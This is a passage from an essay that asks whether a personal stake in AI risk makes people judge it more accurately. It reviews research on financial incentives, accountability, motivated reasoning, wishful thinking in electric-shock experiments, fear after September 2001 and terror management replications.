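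In one of the studies where payment seemed to hurt, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which students had won honours, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Paid participants tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63%. The gap is small, but someone desperate to get p(doom) right could make the same mistake by rejecting a plain average of informed people's estimates for an elaborate argument of their own. Such results are also a problem for Caplan's theory. In *Rational Irrationality* (2000), he concedes that it can't account for evidence that stronger financial incentives make biases worse.

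Caplan's best reply to the experiments is that they are too short. Few last more than a few hours, but people with a real stake can take classes, ask for advice and practise for years. Camerer and Hogarth largely agree. They think useful mental skills, which they call "cognitive capital", build up slowly and that incentives encourage people to acquire them. They cite an estimate that one session of experience improved bidding in an experimental auction about as much as a tenfold increase in pay. So the experiments don't rule out that a person who fears AI could study it for ten years and end up reasoning about it better than most people.

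However, skills often fail to transfer. In another auction experiment, participants learned through practice to avoid overbidding against two rivals. When they then faced five, they should have bid less, but they bid more. Skill at writing software may transfer just as badly to judging superintelligence.

A threat of death is also very different from a cash bonus. In most of these tasks, people had no reason to prefer one answer to another, so more effort could only help or make no difference. Someone who hopes to survive wants a particular answer to be true, and may put the extra effort into defending it. Experiments that pay people to judge accurately whether an electric shock is coming are a closer match, because participants want the answer to be no.

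### Answering to other people

Having to justify a judgement to others can also make people try harder. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when this reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The exception is that people think more self-critically if they expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

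People who know their audience's views can simply agree instead of thinking for themselves, but people who don't know them have to anticipate objections from every side. Pressure to defend an earlier statement encourages people to look for arguments that they were right.

Debate about AI risk seldom meets these conditions. Engineers at an AI company usually have a good idea of what their managers think, and people who post on LessWrong know what most readers there think. Many prominent people have also published a p(doom), so they have a number to defend when they hear a new argument. People in these positions may feel very accountable, but Tetlock's research gives little reason to think that most of this accountability improves their reasoning. It would be more likely to help if they made a private estimate before taking a public position, for readers whose opinions they couldn't guess.

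### What one person's accuracy is worth

Even where effort improves accuracy, people need a reason to make the effort. Suppose that if you judge AI risk correctly, your votes, donations and work will lower your chance of being killed by AI by 1 in 100 million, and that if you judge it wrongly they will achieve nothing. If you value your life at $10 million, being accurate is worth $10 million divided by 100 million, or 10 cents. This is Caplan's *p × D* calculation for voters, with your life in place of a policy. Your accuracy stake is too small to justify reading one article, even though your outcome stake is as large as it could be.

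The result is very different for someone who values all 8 billion people's lives as much as their own. Lowering the risk by 1 in 100 million saves 80 lives on average, which are worth $800 million at $10 million each. The table shows how the value of accuracy changes with a person's influence and with how many people they care about.

| Reduction in AI risk | Own life only | Own life and four loved ones | All 8 billion lives |
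| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 cents | 50 cents | $800 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 | $50 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $800 trillion |

The figure of 1 in 100 million is an assumption, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion for an ordinary selfish person. If a million people together could cut the risk by ten percentage points, each would contribute 1 in 10 million on average, and accuracy would be worth a dollar to each of them. If studying AI risk properly takes 500 hours and an hour of your time is worth $40, the study costs you $20,000. That is worth it for selfish reasons only if it lets you lower the risk by at least 1 in 500. Few people apart from heads of government and leaders of AI companies could hope for that much influence.

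Even slight concern for strangers can make the 500 hours worthwhile, though. With an influence of only 1 in 100 million, it's enough to care about a stranger's life one forty-thousandth as much as your own. This supports Yudkowsky's view that more than your own life has to be at stake, but adding a daughter, as in his example, isn't enough. Even adding four people you love only raises the value of accuracy from 10 cents to 50. To have a substantial reason to be accurate, you have to care about strangers roughly in proportion to how many there are, and most people's concern doesn't grow that way. They may accept that 8 billion deaths would be far worse than one without feeling much more driven to find out how likely those deaths are.

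Influence doesn't solve the problem by itself, because influential people often have other interests. Suppose an Anthropic employee with the average holding of about $44 million at the offer price could lower AI risk by one percentage point. If they value their own life at $10 million, that reduction is worth $100,000 to them. From a purely selfish point of view, it would be a bad bargain if it lowered the value of their shares by even 0.3%. Rich people may put a higher value on their own lives, but at $100 million the break-even loss is still only about 2.3%.

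Private choices are the main exception. Your decision about a pension, a career or a child can take effect without anyone else acting, so an accurate estimate of AI risk is useful to you even if you can do nothing about the risk. For example, money you put away for retirement over 40 years will be worthless to you if AI kills you first, so a steady risk of death reduces the value of your savings just as a lower rate of return would.

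| Chance that AI kills you within 40 years | Equivalent cut in yearly return |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 4.0 |

If your savings earn 5% a year after inflation, a risk of 80% removes most of the reason to delay spending, whereas a risk of 20% barely matters. A saver has good reason to find out which of those figures is closer to the truth, but little reason to care whether the risk is 1% or 10%, even though that difference is enormous for public policy. The table also shows that savers can expect a return of more than 3% even at a risk of 50%, so people who believe the risk is that high and still pay into a pension aren't necessarily insincere.

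The decision to have a child is harder to value in money, but a mistake in either direction could be one of the worst of a person's life. Would-be parents who expect a catastrophe within ten years therefore have a serious reason to check whether they are right. As with savings, though, small differences in their estimate will seldom change the decision. Many people would decide the same way whatever they concluded about the risk, because the choice also depends on much besides AI.

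### Learning without results, and betting on the end of the world

AI risk offers little of the feedback that helps people correct their misjudgements of ordinary dangers. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he would get no feedback on his "final success or failure" for probably at least another ten years. Thirteen years later, a reader asked what the feedback had been, and another eventually replied, "Not good, I'm afraid." That reply was an opinion about how things were going, not a result. AI has not yet killed everyone, but both an optimist and a pessimist who expected a later catastrophe would have predicted that. Someone who misjudges AI risk can therefore work on the problem with great dedication for decades and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

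Caplan argues that an offer to bet makes people reconsider beliefs they had never examined, because being wrong would lose them money. But a pessimist who wins a bet on human extinction can't collect, so the other side has to pay first. Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

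The bet is in effect a loan that Yudkowsky repays only if the world survives. Doubling $100 over 13 years is equivalent to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Whether that is attractive depends on what other loans would cost him. If he could borrow elsewhere at 2% above inflation, he would owe $129 after 13 years, so the bet is better for him only if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is above about 35%. If other loans would cost him 6% above inflation, the bet is a good deal even if he thinks the chance is zero. The terms are similarly ambiguous for Caplan, who earns a decent return if he is right. We can therefore infer much less about what either man believes from this bet than from an ordinary one.

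Larger sums would make the bettors think harder, but pessimists gain from the money only if they spend it before the catastrophe they expect, and then they may be unable to repay it. A sceptic would have to demand security, such as a house, and pessimists who could offer that could probably borrow more cheaply from a bank. Bets on what AI systems will be able to do next year avoid these problems, but like other short-range forecasts they don't directly test anyone's judgement about extinction.

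## Wishful thinking about dangers to oneself

People judging a danger to themselves usually want the answer to be that the danger is small, whereas most participants in the payment experiments had no preferred answer. Psychologists have long asked whether this wish changes what people believe, and economists have recently tested this with electric shocks.

### How people reach the conclusions they want

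The standard account is Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda, a psychologist, defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a piece of reasoning. She separates the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. People who want to be accurate use the memories and rules of thumb that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the ones most likely to lead to it.

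People can't believe whatever they like, though. Kunda thinks they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they accept the unwelcome conclusion if they can't. They don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, so their reasoning feels objective.

One way this happens is that people search their memories selectively. In a study by Kunda and two colleagues, students led to see introversion as desirable remembered more times when they had behaved like introverts, and remembered them faster, than students led to value extraversion. But extraverts in both groups still saw themselves as much more extraverted than introverts saw themselves, so the students' memories limited how far their views of themselves could shift.

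People also judge evidence more harshly when it threatens them. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but only when the supposed health risks were serious. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy and light caffeine drinkers didn't differ in this way. In a later experiment, people who read a study suggesting that their own caffeine habits were dangerous listed fewer strengths in its methods than other readers did. They could still tell the study's stronger parts from its weaker ones, but rated them all lower.

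People can also stop gathering evidence once it favours the conclusion they want. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski describes reasoning as a process that "freezes" at different points depending on what the person wants. Suppose you read articles about a danger one at a time, and each is equally likely to reassure or alarm you. If you stop as soon as the reassuring articles outnumber the alarming ones, and give up after nine, you will finish with a reassuring majority about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if you always read all nine. This can happen even if you judge every article fairly. Few people keep count, so few would know that the reassuring articles were ahead by only one.

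Kunda also suspected that a strong wish to be accurate could make someone who already wants a particular answer more biased, because people who think harder can find better justifications for it. Economists generally expect the opposite, and in 1990 nobody had seriously tested Kunda's idea.

### Comfort as a purchase

Caplan and some other economists assume that people enjoy certain beliefs for their own sake. On this view, a person who adopts a comforting belief gets relief in exchange for making worse decisions.

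George Akerlof and William Dickens applied this idea to dangerous jobs in 1982. According to a summary by FEE, a free-market foundation, they argued that workers take hazardous jobs for the higher wages, later persuade themselves that the jobs are safe, and so don't buy available safety equipment. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker developed a more general theory in which people's beliefs best balance the pleasure of optimism against the harm from worse decisions. They found that a little optimism is usually worthwhile, because a small error does very little harm.

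A simplified model shows why. Let *p* be the risk that the evidence supports and *b* the risk that a person believes in. Let *a* measure dread, meaning how much it hurts to believe in a higher risk, and let *c* measure how much errors cost the believer. The person picks *b* to make the total discomfort as small as possible:

*a × b + c × (b − p)²*

The minimum is at

*b = p − a/(2c)*

or at zero if this formula gives a negative number. With a risk of 20%, *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, the person believes in a risk of 10%. The first percentage point of optimism saves 20 times as much dread as it costs in error. Each further point costs more than the last, and by 10% another one is no longer worth having.

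| Cost of error (*c*) | Belief when the evidence supports 20% |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0% |

Beliefs differ most from the evidence when errors do the believer little harm. The gap doesn't depend on the size of the risk. With *c* at 0.5, someone whose evidence supports a risk of 80% would believe it is 70%. This matters for the dispute over Akerlof and Dickens. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* cites a 1979 finding that workers in more dangerous industries do see their jobs as more dangerous, and that workers who see a risk get higher pay. On this view, workers learn about the dangers from experience and quit if the wage isn't high enough. This is evidence against the idea that workers deny danger altogether, but it is consistent with the model, in which beliefs rise and fall with the true risk but are too low.

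Some wage data suggest that workers do underestimate their risks. Gian, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Do Workers Undervalue COVID-19 Risk?*, estimated that workers received about $124 to $154 in extra pay for each 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from COVID-19, much less than the usual estimates for other risks. The workers may have underestimated the danger, or understood it and accepted too little pay for it.

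An ordinary person's mistakes about AI risk cost them almost nothing, so *c* is close to zero. The model therefore predicts that anyone who feels even slight dread will put the risk at zero, yet many people who dread AI give it a high p(doom). Something other than the cost of mistakes must be stopping them from putting it at zero. Kunda would say that they can't build a convincing case for zero. The shock experiments can test this explanation because the researchers varied both the cost of a mistake and the clarity of the evidence.

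### Patterns that bring a shock

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam each had one wrist wired to a device that gave electric shocks, which the researchers had adjusted until the person rated the pain at 7 to 9 out of 10. A striped pattern appeared on a screen for about a seventh of a second, and the participant had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a shock within eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. The answer had no effect on whether the shock came, but a correct answer could earn money, so participants did best by reporting the tilt as accurately as they could.

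Participants identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns correctly but 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The other experiments were online and used losses of money instead of shocks. The researchers measured wishful thinking by how much more accurate people were on harmless patterns than on dangerous ones, and the table shows this difference.

| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
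| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Main tilt of eight patterns in a row | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether more of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing 50p | about 14 |
| 5 | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Missing a gain of 50p | about −5 |

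Across all participants in the first four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% on harmless patterns and 69.8% on dangerous ones. If half the patterns were harmless, people would have called about 54% of all patterns harmless.

A mistaken belief that their answers controlled the losses doesn't explain the gap, because the 81% of participants who correctly said afterwards that they didn't showed nearly as large a gap as the rest. The effect was also strongest for hard patterns. If fear had just made people answer more randomly, the effect should have been strongest for easy patterns, where people could tell that a loss was likely.

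In each of the first four experiments, the gap grew as the patterns became harder to read. In the shock experiment it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns, too small to rule out chance, and about 8 points for the hardest. Kunda's account would predict this, since an unclear pattern makes the welcome answer easier to defend.

The results for payment fit the economists' model much less well. The researchers varied the bonus for a correct answer by a factor of 20 in the first experiment, 80 in the second and 200 in the third and fourth. People took longer and reported concentrating harder when the bonus was large, so they evidently cared about it. But in the first three experiments they didn't become significantly more accurate or less wishful. When the bonus was £8 in the second experiment, where wishful thinking was strongest, it cost people about 87p on average, roughly what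 they could earn in ten minutes on the website that recruited them. The large bonuses didn't increase wishful thinking, so the results don't clearly support Kunda's suspicion that accuracy goals strengthen bias.

Larger bonuses reduced wishful thinking only where people could use extra effort to get better evidence. In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to look at the dots and could count them. Those who sometimes counted showed less wishful thinking when the bonus was large, but those who never counted did not. The 36 people who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking. Participants chose whether to count, so those who did may have been unusually careful to begin with.

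Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people don't weigh the drawbacks of a comforting belief against its benefits. In their revised model, people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit that depends on how clear the evidence is, but no further. This would explain why people who dread AI don't all put the risk at zero, since their understanding of the evidence limits how optimistic they can be.

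The evidence about AI risk is far less clear than a screen of dots, and effort can't settle the question the way counting the dots can. If the results carry over to AI, people have a lot of room for wishful thinking about its risks, and a larger stake in being accurate won't reduce that much unless they can find better evidence. They might find it by studying a narrower question that can be answered, such as whether a given safety method works on current systems.

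It's less clear how large the effect on p(doom) would be. In the shock experiment, participants also stated how confident they were, and on average they put the chance of having seen a dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true figure was 50%. An error of that size would be trivial compared with the disagreements about AI. But the effect varied a lot between experiments, and the researchers warn against using its size to predict what happens elsewhere. In an earlier working paper on the first experiment, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2019) describe the effect as an instantaneous form of self-deception that leaves little room for deliberate argument. People who think about AI for years have much more time to build a case for what they hope is true, and more time to find its flaws.

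People also differ in how prone they are to wishful thinking. In the shock experiment, 63% were more accurate on harmless patterns, and the rest showed no gap or the opposite one. The later experiments suggest that these differences are partly stable, because a person's wishful thinking in one half of the rounds moderately predicted their wishful thinking in the other half. Those who agreed with statements such as "I often start out expecting the worst" tended to be less wishful. So even if dread makes most people too optimistic about AI, some will expect the worst to prepare for it.

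The fifth experiment compared threats with hopes. Half the participants started with £16 and lost 50p for each bad pattern, while the other half started with nothing and gained 50p for each good one. Both groups could expect to finish with £8, but only the first showed wishful thinking. The second was slightly pessimistic, possibly because some people hedged by saying there was no gain, so that they might at least earn the accuracy bonus if they were right. Fear of a loss seems to distort judgement more than hope of a gain does. This finding is hard to apply to a dying patient who wants AI to find a cure, because the patient could think of the cure as a gain or as escape from a loss.

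### Returning to work in a pandemic

A study from the COVID-19 pandemic comes closer to real life. Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, used a survey of American workers who were at home and would have to return to their workplaces on a date someone else had set. The survey took place in May 2020, when little was known about the virus. It covered more than 3,800 people, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Workers returning to the office become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety* (2022).

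Compared with workers due back later, those due back soon thought they were less likely to catch the virus at work and expected it to make them less ill. They also thought staying at home was riskier. Orhun paraphrases their view of home as "It's probably not as safe as I thought." Their beliefs changed in whichever direction made going back seem less bad, whereas general optimism about the virus would have lowered their estimates of both risks.

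The differences were largest among people aged 60 or over and people with medical conditions that made the virus more dangerous to them. The workers with the most to lose therefore showed the strongest signs of wishful thinking, which suggests that a threat to one's life doesn't necessarily improve judgement. These workers also had no choice about going back, so although they might have taken more precautions if they had estimated the danger accurately, they couldn't have stayed at home.

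The study didn't assign return dates at random. Employers with safer workplaces may have called people back earlier, and workers may have learned about new precautions as the date approached. The researchers tried to allow for such differences, and the extra pessimism about home is hard to explain by them. Still, random assignment would have given stronger evidence.

If people respond to AI in the same way, they may become more optimistic as superintelligence approaches, just when accurate judgement would be most useful. But the workers knew their dates and had to carry on regardless. Nobody knows whether or when superintelligence will arrive, and people who think it is close may try to stop it instead of getting used to the idea.

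In a smaller pandemic experiment, *Motivated Risk Assessments*, Islam (2021) randomly assigned 434 people café vouchers worth either €10 or €1.50. Those with the larger voucher went to cafés more often, and they lowered their estimates of the risk before they went. They also remembered their earlier estimates as lower than they had been, which fits Kunda's account of selective memory. However, Engelmann and colleagues point out that the participants changed their beliefs about the risk to other people, not to themselves, so they may have been trying to relieve guilt rather than dread.

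### Wishes or different starting points

Much apparent motivated reasoning has an innocent explanation. Suppose two people read a study which finds that caffeine is harmful, and both think this finding is three times as likely if caffeine is harmful as if it isn't. If the first person initially thought harm was 50% likely and the second thought it was 10% likely, they should now believe it is 75% and 25% likely, respectively. They still disagree widely, although both have followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The second person may also reasonably suspect that the study is flawed, just as most people would doubt a thermometer that showed 60°C in a cool room.

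The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised this objection against research on political bias in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). When people on the left and right judge the same evidence differently, researchers often conclude that party loyalty is the cause. But the two sides also start with different beliefs, which could produce the same result even if loyalty had no effect on their judgement.

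The political scientist Andrew Little has argued mathematically that a person with a motive can be impossible to tell apart from an unbiased person with different starting beliefs. If someone's wishes always cut their odds of a danger to a third of what the evidence supports, an unbiased person whose starting odds were a third as high would give the same answer after any amount of evidence. Watching how the two respond to new information would therefore not reveal which one was wishful.

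The objection weakens several well-known results. In two studies that Kunda describes, researchers told some students that they had an enzyme deficiency, which was in fact invented. These students rated the deficiency as less serious and the test as less accurate than did students who were told they didn't have it. Their doubts need not be denial, because healthy young people have good reason to question a test that says they are ill. As in the breast cancer problem, a positive result for a rare condition is often a false alarm. Critics have made a similar case against the claim that people learn more from good news about their own future than from bad news. Engelmann and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian updating may explain the findings behind that claim.

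To get around the problem, an experimenter can change what people want without changing what they know. Kunda and a colleague showed students a man who got a perfect score in a sample of a history quiz. They randomly assigned him to be each student's partner or opponent in a later game. Students who expected a partner thought he was better at history than those who expected an opponent did, though his role gave them no information about how much history he knew.

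The shock experiments pass this test easily, because each participant judged both kinds of pattern and the tilt linked to a shock kept changing. Islam's vouchers also pass, since a voucher's value is unrelated to how infectious a café is. Kunda's caffeine study passes only partly. The comparison with men makes different starting beliefs a less likely explanation, but women who drank a lot of coffee may still have differed from other women in ways unrelated to wishful thinking. The workplace study passes only if workers with early and late return dates were otherwise alike.

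No such experiment is possible for the threat of extinction, because everyone is exposed to it and there is no comparison group. An experimenter could randomly give some people shares in an AI company, but that would test the effect of money rather than of mortal danger. The Bayesian objection applies fully to comparisons between professions, which are common in arguments about who is biased on AI.

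### Two remedies

Telling people to be objective does little good. Research on the death penalty offers a better method. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda reviews, supporters and opponents read about two studies, one suggesting that the penalty deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Each side found more fault with the study it disagreed with, and their views ended up further apart.

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston returned to this set-up in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, but these participants were as biased as those given no such advice. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and in this group the bias largely disappeared. This is probably because people who want to be fair usually think they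 already are, so a request for fairness gives them nothing new to do, while the question about the opposite result gives them a specific check.

People can counter uneven scrutiny by asking whether they would accept the same evidence if it pointed the other way. This works whether the uneven scrutiny comes from a wish or from a prior belief. Someone who takes comfort from experts' disagreement about the danger of AI could ask whether they would accept the same disagreement as proof that the danger is large. Pessimists could ask whether a test in which an AI behaved badly would impress them as much if the AI had behaved well. However, the method can't supply missing evidence, and the death-penalty experiment doesn't show how well it works for people who are afraid for their lives.

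In *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008), Yudkowsky advises people to imagine that the thing they dread is true and work out what they would do about it before they ask how likely it is. He describes a woman who believed in souls and had apparently never asked herself how she knew. He suggested that she picture a world without souls and decide how she would live in it. He argues that imagining something as a thought experiment takes less courage than considering whether it is true, and makes that question easier to consider.

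The essay offers no experimental evidence, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Kunda cites research in which people who had acted against their beliefs stopped changing those beliefs to match their actions once they had another way to feel good about themselves. That suggests people distort their beliefs less when the truth threatens them less. But when Engelmann and colleagues cut the possible loss from £5 to 10p, wishful thinking fell by only about 2.7 points, which could have been chance, although people felt less anxious. Wishful thinking disappeared when they presented the same sums as gains, so how people picture an outcome may matter more than how bad it is. The researchers suggest testing whether people are less wishful when they can do something to prevent the harm, which would be closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind.

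For a threat such as losing a job to AI, a line of retreat could be a plan to retrain. For extinction, people can only plan for the years before it. A saver who has worked out that a pension is still worthwhile at a 50% risk of extinction has one less reason to resist that estimate. The exercise could also backfire, since someone who pictures the end of the world in detail may become more frightened and find extinction easier to believe in.

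## How fear and reminders of death change estimates of risk

Fear can make a danger seem larger, which is the opposite of what wishful thinking does. Telling people that AI could kill them might therefore alarm them or push them into denial, and there are psychological theories that predict each reaction.

### Why some dangers feel likelier than others

The psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate dozens of hazards and found that dread and unfamiliarity largely predicted how risky a hazard seemed. People dread a hazard if it could kill many people at once and they can't control it. A hazard seems unfamiliar if it is new or invisible, or if scientists understand it poorly. In one of his surveys, members of an American civic group ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Superintelligence has both sets of qualities to an extreme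 degree, so Slovic's work suggests that people would find it frightening.

In their account of "risk as feelings", the economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues separate emotions that people expect to have later, such as regret, from emotions they have now, such as dread. Someone making a decision can weigh future regret like any other consequence. Present dread is harder to weigh sensibly, because it depends heavily on how vivid and close a danger seems and much less on how probable it is. This may explain why many people aren't very frightened of superintelligence despite Slovic's findings. Few of them can picture how an AI would kill them in the way they can picture a plane hitting a building.

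Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people gave optimistic ones, closer to those of happy people. They attribute the difference to how certain and in control people feel. Frightened people feel unsure what will happen and unable to change it, whereas angry people tend to feel sure who is to blame and able to do something about it.

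### After the September 2001 attacks

Lerner and three colleagues tested this on a real danger after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. They surveyed 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 that November, when letters containing anthrax had added to the alarm. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write about what made them most afraid, angry or sad about the attacks. The fear group then saw and heard a warning about bioterrorism, the anger group saw people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks, and the sadness group saw a pregnant widow in mourning. Everyone then estimated the chance of eight events in the next 12 months, such as being hurt in a terrorist attack or getting the flu.

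In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, people in the fear group gave higher estimates of risk and planned more precautions than people in the anger group. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of that gap. But every group received an emotional prompt, so it's hard to tell how much fear raised the estimates and how much anger lowered them. The clips used as prompts also differed in content, and a warning about anthrax gives even a calm person a reason to worry about it.

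The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that people, on average, put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Even the lower figure was far too high, because about 57 million Americans would have had to be hurt for it to be right. The September 11 attacks had killed about 3,000.

The two figures also contradict each other. The sample represented the whole country, so the average of people's own risks should equal the average American's risk. Fischhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to feel safer than others, or may have known about their own precautions but not other people's. People who greatly overestimated a danger still thought they were safer than others.

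People who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave somewhat higher estimates of the risk of terrorism than people farther away, but not of routine risks such as flu. The higher estimates may have been sensible, since terrorists might strike the same area again, but the attacks were also more vivid there. The difference appeared among men but not women, and among adults but not teenagers.

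### Learning from bad news under threat

Fear might also change how people respond to evidence. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) studied optimistic updating, the tendency to learn more from good news about one's own future than from bad news. Participants estimated their chances of suffering 40 misfortunes, such as burglary or card fraud. After each estimate, they saw how often the event happened to similar people, and later they estimated their own chances again. If the figure for burglary was 30%, it was good news for someone who had guessed 40% but bad news for someone who had guessed 20%.

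Before the task, the researchers told 19 of the 35 people in the analysis that they would later give a speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges. They also showed this group the room where the panel would sit and gave them hard maths problems to solve in 30 seconds. The other 16 got easy problems and expected to write an essay that nobody would judge. This calmer group responded more to good news than to bad. The threatened group responded about equally to both, because it responded more to bad news than the calmer group did. The people whose anxiety rose most also responded most to bad news. The researchers found a similar link among 28 Colorado firefighters, who did the task on duty between calls.

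These samples are small. Because the speech had nothing to do with burglary, the experiment shows how general anxiety may affect learning, not how people treat bad news about the thing they fear. In the electric-shock experiments, people leaned towards the harmless answer.

Research on larger threats gives mixed support to the theory that anxiety removes the bias towards good news. *Large environmental changes reduce valence-dependent belief updating* reports that people took in good and bad news about COVID-19 equally during the pandemic. But this did not depend on changes in their anxiety, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Climate change is a slower danger that everyone shares, and in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, 604 people responded slightly more to good news about it than to bad. About 47% favoured good news, 33% bad news, and the rest treated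 them equally.

Punit Shah, Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and others have argued that optimistic updating is a statistical artefact, because the method used to measure it can make unbiased people look biased. Suppose a careful driver thinks that the average person has a 30% chance of a serious accident and that their own chance is half that, 15%. The driver then learns that the average is 20%. Researchers who compare 20% with 15% will call this bad news and expect the driver's estimate to rise. But the average is lower than the driver thought, so a driver who still believes their risk is half the average should lower their estimate to 10%. The researchers would record this as a failure to learn from bad news. A reckless driver could produce the opposite error, but most people think they are safer than average, so the errors don't cancel out.

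Garrett and colleagues reply that the bias also appears when researchers sort the news by people's estimates of the average. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, report it for both pleasant and unpleasant events and call the critics' methods flawed. The debate has since moved to neutral events, which should not prompt wishful thinking. A 2022 study reported the same pattern for neutral events, which would suggest that the bias is an artefact, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failure to replicate that result.

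The threat experiment is less exposed to this criticism than the work on optimistic updating in general. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so an artefact of the method should have affected both groups. The threatened group's first estimates did differ somewhat, but the result held when the researchers allowed for that.

It's less clear that optimistic updating applies to extinction. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) found it when people estimated their own risks, but people's prior beliefs could explain the uneven learning about risks to the population. Human extinction is both kinds of risk at once. Because it would kill everyone, nobody can be safer from it than average, in the way a careful driver can hope to be safer than average on the road.

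### Whether reminders of death make people defensive

According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, people push the certainty of death out of mind because they would find it unbearable to dwell on. They also cling to things that will outlast them, such as their nation or religion, and defend those more strongly when reminded that they will die. If the theory is right, people who are warned that AI will kill everyone could respond by rejecting the warning and holding on to whatever they already believed.

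Experimenters usually test the theory by asking some people to write about their own death and others to write about something else, such as watching television. Psychologists call the first group's heightened awareness of death mortality salience. After an unrelated task, everyone judges something that supports or threatens their values. In a 1994 experiment, Americans preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly if they had first thought about their own death.

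*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat this experiment with more than 2,200 people at 21 American laboratories. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure that the research team had developed with several of the original researchers and other experts. The rest designed their own from the published description, without expert advice. The team wanted to test whether expert advice helps replication, but couldn't tell because neither group found the effect.

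This result doesn't disprove the theory. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and at least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study then. The unusually political period might have changed how Americans reacted to essays about their country. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* reports that defenders of the theory also argue the analysis risked missing a real effect.

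But Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report further failed replications. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, combined 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, so the effect might be small, absent or reversed.

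Reminders of death make people think about death, but the effect is very small. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested this with more than 3,400 students in 22 laboratories. Some wrote about their own death and others about dental pain. Many then completed word fragments, such as "coff", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Six of the 25 fragments could form death-related words, and those who had written about death gave 0.17 more of these words on average. The effect was strongest immediately after the writing task, although many terror management theorists hold that people suppress thoughts of death at first and the effects emerge only after a delay.

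Rife and colleagues suggest that a few minutes of writing may be too weak a reminder of death to set off any defences. Someone who comes to believe that they and their children will probably die from AI within ten years has had a much stronger reminder, so the failed replications provide little evidence about how that person would react. The replications do show that terror management theory is an unreliable basis for predicting how the public will respond to a warning.

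### Do people avoid messages about extinction?

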